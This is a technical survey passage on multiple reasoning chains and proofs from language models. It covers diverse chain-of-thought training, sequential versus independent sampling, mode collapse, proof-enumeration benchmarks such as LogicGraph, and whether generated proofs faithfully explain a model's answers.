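Each training input contains a question, any answer options, and the number of chains to write, $k$. The target output is $k$ numbered chains followed by a final answer. Because the model writes the chains in order, every word of the first can influence the second. The user can choose $k$ when asking a question.

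GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the training chains. Puerto and colleagues varied them with prompts such as "Let's think like a detective step by step", requested up to four per question and kept only those that led to the correct answer. The questions came from nine datasets covering mathematics, science, logic and other kinds of reasoning. For two of the datasets, where the answer is a span of text, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer and asked for reasons, so those chains were post-hoc explanations. A model can learn useful reasoning from them, but it also learns to imitate text written to justify a known answer.

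Puerto and colleagues controlled the comparison well by training a second version of each model on the same questions and chains, but with one chain per example. Saha and colleagues had similarly trained PRover-all with one proof per example. The table gives average validation scores over eight datasets and three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary training | DCoT, 1 chain | 2 chains | 3 chains | 4 chains |
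|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 47.5 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| Phi 2 (2.7 billion) | 63.5 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.3 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.4 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 66.7 |

A second chain raised the average by 0.8 to 1.5 points. A third and fourth made little difference, except on grade-school mathematics, where three chains usually did best. The gain is fairly clear for the two Llama models, but Phi 2's scores varied by more than two points between training runs. For Llama 2 7B, DCoT training added 2.0 points when the model generated only one chain, and the second chain added another 1.2, so much of that model's improvement did not depend on having an earlier chain to work from.

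Puerto and colleagues also compared DCoT with independent sampling by running the ordinarily trained models four times per question and taking a majority vote. On the test sets, one DCoT response scored higher than the vote for both Phi models (49.4 against 46.5 for Phi 1.5) but lower for both Llama models (60.8 against 62.9 for Llama 2 7B). Results were mixed on tasks outside the training data. On one set of arithmetic problems, Phi 1.5's score fell from 40.5 with one chain to 30.0 with two.

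### New arguments or revisions?

Puerto and colleagues wanted later chains to improve on earlier ones. Despite the method's name, they did not want the model always to write different chains. They say the model has no need to change the first chain if it is correct.

To see how a second chain helps, they examined 31 questions that Llama 2 7B got wrong when it wrote one chain and right when it wrote two. In ten cases, the first chain differed between the two runs, so the improvement might not have come from the second chain. In 15 of the other 21, the second chain took a different approach, and in the remaining six it corrected a conclusion, a step or the way the answer was written. Because they selected only successes, these counts do not show how often a second chain takes a different approach in general.

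A different approach is not always a second valid argument. In one question, Cornelia has visited 42 countries, of which 20 are in Europe and 10 in South America, and half of the rest are in Asia. The model's first chain halves the total of 42 and arrives at 11 Asian countries. The second subtracts 30 from 42, halves the remaining 12 and arrives at 6. Puerto and colleagues classify this as a different reasoning pattern, but the first chain is mistaken, so the two chains provide only one valid way to solve the problem.

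The chains in a DCoT response can therefore contradict one another, unlike Emma's three proofs, which all support the same answer. When they do, the model has to choose between their answers. On three multiple-choice datasets, Puerto and colleagues found 12 cases in which the third chain gave a wrong answer and the model's final answer came from an earlier, correct chain. A reader of such a response can see an answer that the model generated and then dropped, which a single chain might have left out. Accuracy scores do not show whether the text of any chain actually determined the final choice.

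However, all three chains gave the same answer for 967 of 1,141 questions (85%) on the same three datasets. The chains might still have argued for that answer in different ways, but there is some evidence that they repeated each other. Puerto and colleagues looked at 40 questions that the model got wrong with three chains. The third chain was the same as the second in 26 cases, and all three chains differed in only three cases. They acknowledge that training on varied chains does not guarantee variety when the model answers a new question.

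### When earlier answers reduce variety

Larger models also repeat themselves. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and sequential solutions from newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In the sequential condition, the model received either its last solution or all its earlier ones, with a short instruction such as "Please re-answer." For the same number of solutions, independent sampling was generally more accurate on competition mathematics and programming problems.

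The sequential solutions were also more alike. Gu and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, then calculated the cosine similarity between solutions, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For Qwen3-14B's mathematics solutions, the average was 0.92 with independent sampling and 0.96 when the model was given all its earlier solutions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs, the averages were 0.88 and 0.97. Sequential solutions were more similar for every model tested, with both embedding models. Cosine similarity is a rough measure of variety because it depends on wording and subject matter as well as the argument. The PIN and fingerprint proofs would probably score as very similar, although they rely on different facts.

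In one example, Qwen3-14B had to count certain triples of whole numbers. Its seventh and eighth solutions both assumed that sums of cubes are spread evenly over the possible remainders, and both gave the answer 147, in nearly the same words, when the correct answer was 735. The eighth solution was largely a copy of the seventh, so someone who saw only that the two agreed might wrongly take this as support for the answer.

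Gu and colleagues tested other possible causes of the difference in accuracy. The difference remained when the best solution was chosen in the same way for both methods. Input length did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not make independent solutions less accurate. However, the amount the models wrote before answering did change. With several earlier solutions in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought on the programming problems became much shorter, eventually averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens.

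Gu and colleagues also plotted attention patterns in Qwen3-14B, which show how strongly the computation at each word draws on earlier words. They found patterns typical of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. The patterns appeared whether the earlier solutions were right or wrong. This fits the idea that the model was copying, but the plots cover only a few questions, and the researchers did not disable these heads to see whether the repetition stopped.

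Better feedback reduced the problem. When the programming models received the actual errors from every test their last program had failed, sequential sampling caught up with independent sampling for two of the three models. A model can move away from an earlier attempt when feedback identifies specific errors in it.

### When earlier answers increase variety

An instruction to give different answers can also have this effect. Kang and Zhang (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to name districts in China where an imaginary treasure might have landed, and collected 500 names in each condition. When the model gave one name per call, without seeing the others, the 500 names included only 11 different places. The number was 22 when it had to give five different names per call, and 80 when it had to give ten.

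In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with open-ended requests, such as asking for a riddle. GPT-4o gave an average of fewer than three meaningfully different responses in ten independent attempts. Keeping the previous responses in the conversation and asking for a different one could increase variety.

These findings are compatible with those of Gu and colleagues because the instructions were different. Repeating an earlier answer satisfies a request to answer again, but not a request to name a different place. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since it is easy to name another district, but a second valid proof may be hard to find or may not exist. Iterative-multiPRover is closer to the Kang and Zhang experiment because its training targets for each question are distinct proofs.

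Because of copying and deliberate variety, we can't treat the explanations in one response as independent samples. Suppose most of a model's explanations over many separate runs relied on the PIN. A response that had to contain three different arguments would make Emma's three routes look equally common, while one that repeated its first argument would probably mention only the PIN.

Kang and Zhang point out another problem with generating full solutions in sequence. Later solutions tend to reuse intermediate steps from earlier ones, so they are incomplete on their own. If a second proof about Emma began from the clearance the first had established, it would leave out facts it needs to be a proof. To avoid this, they have the model write short sketches of different methods in sequence, then expand each sketch without access to the other solutions. They used this procedure to train a 7-billion-parameter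 model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the model was about as accurate in a single attempt as one trained with independent samples, but its score for getting at least one of several attempts right was 9% higher.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains a model to first write several candidate solutions in parallel, so they cannot copy from one another, and then to produce a final solution from the problem and all the candidates. The training rewards the candidates as a group, which encourages variety, and rewards the final solution for being correct.

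Asking for variety can also make the first answer worse. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give several different answers after one chain of thought and compared it with a version trained to give one answer and sampled several times. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be reasonable, the share of distinct answers in a set of three rose from 62% to 100%, and the share of correct ones from 62% to 79%. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen answer from the single-answer version. The single-answer version also scored 42% when Puri and colleagues prompted it for several diagnoses, so the drop was not specific to the new training. On programming problems, the new training increased variety and raised first-answer accuracy from 29% to 49%.

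This method uses fewer tokens because the model considers all the answers in one chain of thought. On the medical questions, a set took 677 tokens on average, compared with 1,191 for the independent samples. A doctor would get three possible diagnoses from it, but only one account of how the model arrived at them.

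## How many of the valid proofs language models find

A general-purpose language model can write several proofs without multiPRover's special training. Researchers can run the model repeatedly on the same prompt or ask for a list of different proofs in one response. Only the repeated runs show how often the model produces each proof.

### Independent samples and lists

Repeated sampling became popular as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought per question and chose the most common final answer. They reasoned that a problem often has several correct solutions, which all lead to the same answer, while faulty chains are less likely to agree. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

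The vote counts only each chain's final answer. If all 40 chains about Emma end in "true", the result is the same whether they all use the PIN or a mixture of the three proofs. To see which proofs the model writes, one has to keep the chains and sort them by the premises they use. The share of chains that use a proof then estimates how often the model writes it. For a proof that appears in a quarter of all runs, an estimate from 40 chains has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

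These frequencies also depend on the sampling settings. At temperature $T$, a token that originally had probability $p$ gets a weight of $p^{1/T}$, so temperatures below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Suppose one token decides whether a chain about Emma starts with the PIN or the fingerprint, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, which Wang and colleagues used for two of their four models, the weights are 0.81 and 0.01, and the fingerprint's probability falls to about 1.2%. For three of the models, they also sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at each point, so a route that had to start with any other token could never appear.

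### How many samples a rare route needs

Suppose a model takes a certain route with probability $q$ in each run. The chance that $k$ independent runs all miss it is $(1-q)^k$, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

The table gives this chance for 16 runs, along with the number of runs needed to raise it to 95%.

| Probability of the route per run | Chance of seeing it in 16 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
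|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% | 149 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 59 |
| 0.10 | 81% | 29 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 11 |

If a model used the PIN in 70% of runs, the escort in 25% and the fingerprint in 5%, a set of 16 runs would cover 85% of Emma's proofs on average. Nearly all of the shortfall would come from sets that missed the fingerprint proof.

By the same formula, a route that the model takes in 17% of runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of 16 runs. If 16 chains don't mention the fingerprint, that is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't usually mention it, but not proof that it never does.

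The formula applies only when all runs are independent and use the same prompt and settings, so it does not apply to a list.

### Training can make rare routes rarer

Companies usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, partly on human judgements of which responses are better. This can make its responses much more alike, a problem known as mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to these judgements. In 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct, the raters tended to consider the more typical response more helpful. The researchers measured how typical a response was by its probability under a model without the further training.

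They then worked out what this preference does to a model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the original model's probability of response $y$. If training rewards typical text with weight $\alpha$ and penalises departures from the original model with weight $\beta$, then among equally good responses the ideal trained model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

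This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$. If $\gamma = 2$ and there are only two routes, both equally good, the probability of the less common one falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the chance of seeing it in 16 runs drops from 81% to 18%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured this loss of variety with poems written by successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. On a scale where 100% is maximum variety, the model scored 45.4% before the further training, 20.8% after it had learned to imitate example responses and 10.8% after training on preferences. Other researchers report similar effects outside poetry. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, all the answers sampled after such training had essentially the same meaning. According to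 *PRISM* (2026), mode collapse is a problem for training on mathematics and code because a model whose samples are all variants of one solution gets little useful feedback.

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method meant to recover the variety. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. In the poetry experiment, this kept the score at around 30% after both stages of training. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as naming a US state, it also produced more of the correct answers than repeated single requests or ordinary lists did, and almost no wrong ones.

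Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, ordinary lists 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for many answers with one that also asked for their probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers with the plain request and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

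The evidence suggests that a model's stated probabilities can't replace repeated sampling. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for US states closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. But when Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked it for one state at a time, it mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities therefore described the web text much better than they described the model's usual answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. If a model listed Emma's three proofs and gave the fingerprint a probability of 20%, one would still have to run the model many times to find out how often it argued from the fingerprint.

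### How LogicGraph counts proofs

Unlike these experiments, *LogicGraph* (Wu et al., February 2026) requires models to write proofs. Each of its 900 problems has between 2 and 19 minimal proofs, and the model has to find as many as it can.

Wu and colleagues get their complete lists of minimal proofs by building each problem backwards. Their program starts with the conclusion and chooses one of seven basic forms of argument. If it chooses modus ponens to derive $Q$, it creates the premises "$P$" and "if $P$ then $Q$", each of which it can derive from further premises. Once it has a chain, it returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another way of reaching it. The program gives every new premise a new symbol unless it deliberately reuses one, so that two branches do not accidentally combine into a proof that is missing from the list.

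DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a language model, then turns the symbols into English statements about a realistic subject. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, checks that every step follows from its premises, that the conclusion can be reached and that the premises don't contradict one another. These checks don't search for additional proofs, so the claim that the lists are complete depends on how the program assigns symbols.

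One problem asks for proofs that a research team will complete a study of drought-resistant wheat. The problem has 17 rules, three facts and four minimal proofs. The shortest is a proof by cases. The team does its fieldwork in spring or summer. Summer fieldwork leads to a completed study, and so does spring fieldwork if the team has advanced sensors, which it does. Another proof uses rules about ethics. The team has not violated the guidelines, so it is following them, and a team that follows them does not publish preliminary findings. If the team did not complete the study, it would publish preliminary findings, so it must complete the study.

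The language model receives the premises and the conclusion and must give all distinct valid proofs in one response, citing the premises used in every step. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp separates the response into individual proofs and translates each step into formal logic. Prover9 then checks whether each step follows from the premises cited for it and whether the conclusion follows from all the premises the proof uses.

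This procedure agreed with human judges on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, judging alone with the reference proofs for comparison, agreed with them on 77.3% and 71.5%. In one case, a proof left out a rule it needed. Language models judging the proof accepted the step, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves, while Prover9 rejected it. The four human judges all co-wrote the paper, so the agreement has not been independently checked.

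The main measures are:

- Success rate is the share of problems for which the model gives at least one valid proof.
- Precision is the share of the model's proofs that are valid.
- Solution recall is another name for coverage.
- Family recall is the share of proof families that the model finds. A family is a group of proofs with intermediate inferences in common.

Emma's PIN and fingerprint proofs belong to one family because both go from clearance to the vault, and the escort proof forms another. A model that found only the PIN and escort proofs would therefore have a family recall of 1.

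### What the models found

Wu and colleagues tested 16 model versions, all from 2025. The table shows eight of them, with scores in percent.

| Model | Success rate | Precision | Solution recall | Solution recall, 8 or more proofs | Family recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 96.1 | 90.1 | 59.6 | 48.5 | 79.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.8 | 73.4 | 51.1 | 39.5 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2 | 76.9 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 69.1 |
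| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88.0 | 77.0 | 39.8 | 26.3 | 61.0 |
| o3 | 58.3 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 10.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7 | 47.8 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.6 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

The best model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, almost always found at least one valid proof but missed about 40% of the valid proofs. It found 70.0% of them on problems with two to four proofs and 48.5% on problems with eight or more. The share of problems where it found at least one proof rose slightly, from 93.0% to 97.3%, probably because finding one is easier when there are more.

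Wu and colleagues conclude that models tend to commit early to one route and fail to explore others. This is a fair description of o3 but fits Gemini-3-Pro-Preview much less well. On the problems with eight to 19 proofs, o3's recall was 10.8%, an average of between one and two proofs per problem. Gemini's was 48.5%, an average of at least four. Gemini also found 75.3% of the families on these problems, so it usually found most of the general strategies but missed many of the variations within them.

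The wheat problem shows the same differences on a small scale. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview found three of the four proofs, one from each of the three families. o3 wrote several solutions, but they were all versions of the same proof. The standard version of Qwen3-235B wrote six solutions, of which only two were valid. Its thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, found all four proofs without a mistake. All four models would have passed a test that required only one valid proof.

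Longer reasoning raised average recall from 8.2% to 45.8% for Qwen3-235B and from 16.5% to 39.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but only from 12.9% to 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's score is surprisingly low for a model newer than o3. Wu and colleagues group it with the general models rather than the reasoning models, so its score may have more to do with how they ran it than with its ability.

Success and precision also fell as the number of proof steps rose, and recall often fell sooner and faster. In LogicGraph, the number of steps has almost no correlation with the number of proofs (about 0.06), so these declines are not just a result of longer problems having more proofs to find.

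### Errors and limits

In most of the invalid proofs, a conclusion did not follow from the premises cited for it, or a necessary premise was missing. In one attempt at the wheat problem, a model stated that fieldwork takes place in spring or summer, added that summer fieldwork leads to a completed study, and concluded that the team completes the study without addressing the spring case. Wu and colleagues think that models often identify the required conclusion and invent intermediate steps to reach it.

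That explanation fits some of the examples, but the error counts are weak evidence for it. A language model labeled the errors, and its instructions required a logical error for every failed step but made errors in understanding the premises optional, so logical errors had to be at least as common. A missing premise can also be a rule that the model writing the proof used but didn't write down. Prover9 rejects the step whether or not the model used the rule, because it checks only what the proof cites.

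LogicGraph's premises are also artificial, and its rules have no exceptions or uncertainty, unlike most rules outside a logic exercise. Every model was asked for all the proofs in a single response, so we don't know how many the models would have found in 16 or 100 independent runs, or if asked for one more proof at a time in a conversation. Some could have found more proofs but may have stopped because the list was getting long. The scores also don't show which proof, if any, a model would have relied on to decide whether the conclusion was true.

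Newer models do not yet appear to have published LogicGraph scores. The best models of late 2025 scored much higher than others from the same year, so later models may score above 59.6%.

### Finding every proof with a program

A logic program can find every minimal proof if the premises are already in formal logic. Researchers call this task axiom pinpointing when they work with description logics, which are formal languages for describing categories and the relations between them. A common approach uses one proof to find the next.

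Suppose the program has found Emma's PIN proof, which uses P1, P4 and P6. Any other minimal proof must leave out at least one of these premises, because a proof that used all three would contain the whole PIN proof and would not be minimal. The program removes each of the three in turn and looks for a proof from the remaining premises. Without P1, it might find the fingerprint proof. It would then keep P1 out, remove each premise of the fingerprint proof in turn, and find the escort proof. A branch of the search ends when the remaining premises no longer entail the conclusion. When every branch has ended, the program has found all the minimal proofs.

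This gives full coverage and no invalid proofs, which none of the language models achieved on LogicGraph. But it works only for rule bases without negation as failure, and a mistake in the translation could add or remove proofs.

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of search. It has 1,379 problems about law and finance in which some rules govern other rules. For example, a contract may have its own travel policy that overrides the ordinary one. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verifies the answers, and a separate program lists the ways of deriving each one.

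The program works backwards from the answer. Whenever a step needs several premises, it combines every derivation of one premise with every derivation of the others. Let $N(c)$ be the number of derivations of a statement $c$, with $N = 1$ for anything given in the problem. Before the program removes duplicates and unnecessary derivations,

$$N(c) = \sum_{r}\ \prod_{i} N(p_{r,i}),$$

where $r$ ranges over the ways to derive $c$ in one step, and $p_{r,1}, p_{r,2}, \ldots$ are the premises that $r$ needs. Emma has clearance by PIN or fingerprint, so there are $1 + 1 = 2$ derivations of her clearance. She may enter the vault by clearance or escort, so there are $2 + 1 = 3$ derivations of the conclusion.

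At the end, the program removes a derivation if another uses the same named rules with only some of its facts, or the same rules and facts in a smaller derivation. A derivation of an intermediate step may use an additional fact that a later step needs anyway, so removing that derivation earlier could discard part of the shortest complete proof.

Wu, Xu and colleagues prove that the program finds every minimal derivation if the problem is finite and not circular and the translation into logic is faithful. Their problems have 192 derivations on average. This number is not directly comparable with LogicGraph's 2 to 19 proofs, because HOLogicBench can count derivations with the same premises separately if their structure differs.

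In HOLogicBench, models give an answer and one explanation rather than all of these derivations. The explanation is compared with the whole set so that a model doesn't lose marks for an unusual but valid derivation. The 16 model configurations answered 53.9% of the problems correctly on average, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered 66.0%. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, checked 80 correct answers and found errors in the reasoning of 12.

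The paper also reports "coverage", which here means the share of the steps in one reference derivation that a model's explanation contains. On a sample of 500 problems, five models scored between 19.9% and 31.5%. The models may have used some of the missing steps without stating them, since their outputs averaged about 450 tokens across the benchmark, while the reference explanations averaged about 6,800.

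### When there are too many proofs to list

Because the formula for $N(c)$ involves multiplication, a complete list of proofs can be useless even when the problem is easy to understand. Suppose Emma has to pass through ten doors, each with its own PIN reader and fingerprint reader, and she can use either reader at every door. Each door requires two facts, two rules for getting clearance and one rule for passing through, so there are 50 premises. The two choices at each door give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal proofs. Each proof uses 30 premises, so a complete list would cite premises 30,720 times. A person could learn just as much from the single sentence "Either reader works at every door", or from one graph of the two alternatives at each door.

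Coverage is a misleading measure of a set in a case like this. Suppose a model chooses between the two readers at random, with equal probability, at every door. Sixteen independent runs would contain only about 1.6% of the 1,024 proofs on average, but there would be a 99.97% chance that the runs together used both the PIN and the fingerprint at every one of the ten doors. Someone could then work out all the proofs from those 16 runs.

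## Whether a correct proof shows how the model reached its answer

A model might list every valid proof without having used any of them to reach its answer. Saha and colleagues nonetheless present multiPRover's sets of proofs as a way to understand the model's reasoning.

### The case for a set

Saha and colleagues give an example in which the statement in the question is already among the facts. PRover's proof is that one fact. They call this a simple lookup and say it limits our understanding of what the model can do. Iterative-multiPRover outputs the same proof and two longer ones, which they say makes its reasoning more transparent and easier to verify.

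The vault example shows why this is attractive. Suppose the premises also stated outright that Emma may enter the vault. A model that can only match a question to an identical sentence would cite that sentence and answer "true". A model that could have worked through the PIN and the clearance might do the same, so the one-fact proof doesn't distinguish between them. If a model also outputs the PIN proof, with the right premises and arrows, it can evidently do more than match sentences.

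Several proofs can show more about the model's abilities than a single proof, but not necessarily more about how it reached its answer. If the model answered by matching the sentence, then the one-fact proof is the faithful explanation and the longer proofs are post-hoc. Anyone who read the whole set as an account of the model's reasoning would think that reasoning was more elaborate than it was.

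### Where the answer and the proofs come from

As in PRover, the answer classifier in both variants of multiPRover does not receive the proofs, so removing the node and edge classifiers from a trained model would not change any of its answers. Neither the answer loss nor the Hungarian loss penalises a mismatch between the answer and the proofs, so training does not require them to agree. In the PRover paper, Saha and colleagues mention predicting the answer from the proof as an alternative design, but they did not build it.

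The correct proofs in the training data come from the rule base alone, so a conventional program can list them without access to any model, as Wu and colleagues do for LogicGraph. If multiPRover always produced the complete correct set, anyone with such a program could predict its output. The output would then show only that the model can produce the proofs. Outputs from different models would differ only in their mistakes, so the more accurate a proof generator is, the less its output reveals about how the model works.

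The best reason to think a correct proof shows how PRover reached its answer is that the answer and the proof use the same embeddings, and learning to produce proofs changes those embeddings. There is good evidence that training on proofs affected how PRover answered questions. Clark and colleagues' model has the same answer classifier but no proof classifiers. When both models were trained only on questions of depth 0, PRover's answers on the full DU5 test set were about 15 percentage points more accurate.

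PRover's results on Birds-Electricity, the hand-written rule bases, also suggest that its proofs and answers are connected. When its proof was correct, its answer was almost always correct too. When its proof was wrong, its answer was right only about 31% of the time, compared with about 95% on DU5. RoBERTa probably misrepresents the premises sometimes when the text is unfamiliar, which causes errors in both the proof and the answer. A shared source of error is some evidence that the two draw on the same information. It is not evidence that the model followed the proof, and it can't show which of Emma's three proofs the model followed.

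### Right answers without right proofs

On the DU5 test set, Iterative-multiPRover answered 99.5% of questions correctly, but it gave both the correct answer and the whole correct set of proofs for only 85.5%. It therefore answered 14% of questions correctly without giving the correct set of proofs. The limit of three proofs per question accounts for at most two of those 14 percentage points.

The gap was much larger with less training. After training on 10,000 examples, the model answered 86.1% of questions correctly, but it gave both the right answer and a complete, correct set of proofs for only 39.5%. PRover had a similar gap at depth 5, where 99.3% of its answers but only 65.1% of its proofs were correct.

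These gaps show that the models learn to answer long before they learn to write out proofs reliably. They don't prove that the models answered without reasoning through a proof, because a model might have used the right premises internally while the edge classifier got one arrow wrong, which exact matching would count as a failure. Training on proofs also made almost no difference to answer accuracy when all of DU5 was available. PRover scored 99.3% and Clark and colleagues' answer-only model scored 99.2%.

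A generated set can still help show what a model can and can't do. If multiPRover never lists the fingerprint proof, or draws an arrow from Emma's fingerprint to the rule about PINs, it may fail to distinguish the two rules. Among the depth-5 questions where PRover chose the wrong premises, it left out necessary premises without adding unnecessary ones in 42% of cases, and added unnecessary premises without leaving out any necessary ones in 25%. Errors like these suggest what to investigate, but finding out whether they affect the answer takes a separate test.

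### Systems that derive the answer through the proof

A more direct approach is to make the answer depend on the proof. Only one of ProofWriter's two versions does this. The other, the all-at-once version, receives the premises and the question, then writes the answer followed by the whole proof. Because a language model writes from left to right, the proof comes too late to influence the answer. Tafjord and colleagues themselves call these proofs post hoc.

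They tried to reduce the problem by checking each step separately. For the PIN proof, they would give ProofWriter only P1 and P4 and ask whether Emma has clearance. When the proofs were no longer than those in training, nearly all the correct ones passed. A model trained up to depth 3 and tested at depth 5 did worse. It produced a correct proof for 27.4% of the questions, but a correct proof in which every step passed for only 13.8%. Even a proof that passes may not be faithful, because the check shows only that the model accepts each step when asked, not that it used those steps to reach the answer.

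The iterative version receives the premises without the question. In each round, it writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule and lists the premises it used. The conclusion is then added to the premises for the next round. For Emma, it might first conclude from P1 and P4 that she has clearance, and then from that and P6 that she may enter the vault. When the model finds nothing more to conclude, a simple program checks whether the statement is among the conclusions and, if it is, answers "true". The answer therefore depends on the steps, and would have been "false" if the model had stopped after concluding that Emma has clearance.

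Because the model isn't given the question, it can't choose steps to justify an answer it has already reached. But it has to derive every conclusion it can, which may mean 20 or more for one rule base. The method is much more accurate on long proofs. After training up to depth 3, the iterative version answered 98.9% of depth-5 questions correctly and gave correct proofs for 87.8%, compared with 72.9% and 27.4% for the all-at-once version.

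*FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) points out that iterative ProofWriter could still reach a conclusion partly from sentences it doesn't cite, because within each round it has the whole rule base as input and writes the conclusion before the premises. Tafjord and colleagues' results show that a right answer can come with a wrong proof. At depth 2, under the closed-world assumption, 99.5% of the answers were right but only 91.7% of the proofs were.

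FaiRR closes this gap by dividing each round among three separately trained networks. The first receives the statement and the whole rule base and selects a rule, here P4. The second receives the statement, that rule and the facts, and selects the facts to combine with the rule, here P1. The third receives only P1 and P4 and generates the conclusion that Emma has clearance. It can't use her fingerprint because that isn't in its input.

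*Selection-Inference* (2022) takes much the same approach with an ordinary language model of 7 billion parameters and a few worked examples in the prompt. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins first let the model write out the premises, but it often made some up. They therefore had it score each available premise and took the most probable one, repeating this until they had enough for a step. The model then wrote a conclusion from the selected premises alone, without the question. After a fixed number of rounds, the last conclusion became the answer. A follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), also requires the selected premises to come from the given statements and the conclusions already drawn from them.

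Creswell and colleagues class PRover's proofs as post-hoc rationalisation. They place ordinary chain of thought in a grey area, because it comes before the answer but nothing forces the answer to depend on it. The table compares the designs.

| System | Answer depends on the steps | Question available when choosing steps | Input when writing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, all-at-once | no | yes | all premises and the question |
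| ProofWriter, iterative | yes | no | all premises and earlier conclusions |
| FaiRR | yes | yes | selected rule and facts |
| Selection-Inference | yes | yes | selected premises |

The restricted input seems to make FaiRR less dependent on irrelevant details. When Sanyal and colleagues replaced the names in the test questions with names not in the training data, FaiRR answered 96.8% of the questions correctly and iterative ProofWriter 89.6%. But when they replaced the attributes instead, ProofWriter did slightly better, with 97.8% to FaiRR's 96.7%.

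### What faithfulness by construction leaves out

People sometimes describe systems like FaiRR as faithful by construction. This is accurate in that the system wrote each conclusion from the premises it cites and took its answer from those conclusions. But these two facts leave out much of what one might want to know about the model's reasoning.

A correct proof doesn't show why the system selected a step. FaiRR's rule selector receives both the statement and the entire rule base. It might have learned that statements about people with several facts are usually true, and so selected rules that lead to the statement. The resulting PIN proof would be valid, and the answer would depend on it, but the proof wouldn't show why the selector chose those rules. The design limits this problem because the selector can't produce the answer "true" unless the third network derives the statement.

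FaiRR offers much less protection against stopping too soon. If the selector picks no further step, FaiRR answers "unknown" and gives no proof. Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and found that 80% came from stopping too soon. FaiRR therefore explains its "true" answers far better than its "unknown" ones.

The proof also doesn't show why FaiRR took one route rather than another. When several rules could come next, Sanyal and colleagues pick one at random. If FaiRR uses the PIN rather than the escort to prove that Emma may enter, the reason may be only chance.

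The proof also doesn't show how the system carried out a step. Knowing exactly which premises went into a step is much better than not knowing, but FaiRR's third network, which turns them into a conclusion, is still a neural network. The remaining 20% of the errors were conclusions that didn't follow from the selected premises.

A system that works this way normally gives one proof for each answer. Iterative ProofWriter derives Emma's clearance only once, from either the PIN or the fingerprint. To get a set of proofs, the system would have to follow several branches, such as three that derive access to the vault from the PIN, the fingerprint and an escort. The meaning of the set would then depend on how the system combines the branches.

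- If the system answers as soon as one branch succeeds, only that branch explains the answer.
- If it takes a majority vote, all three contributed, although any two would have been enough.
- If it scores the branches and keeps the best, the other two affected the answer only by losing the comparison.

If a vote decides the answer, the three proofs together would be a more faithful account of it than any one of them. This is the clearest case in which several explanations reveal more about a single answer than one does. But we would know this from the program that counts the votes, not from the proofs.

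### Deleting premises

If a model isn't designed to derive its answer from the proof, researchers can change the premises and check whether the answer changes. When Clark and colleagues deleted critical sentences, their model still answered "true" in 19% of cases, although no proof was left. In those cases, its answer to the shortened problem must have rested on something other than a valid proof.

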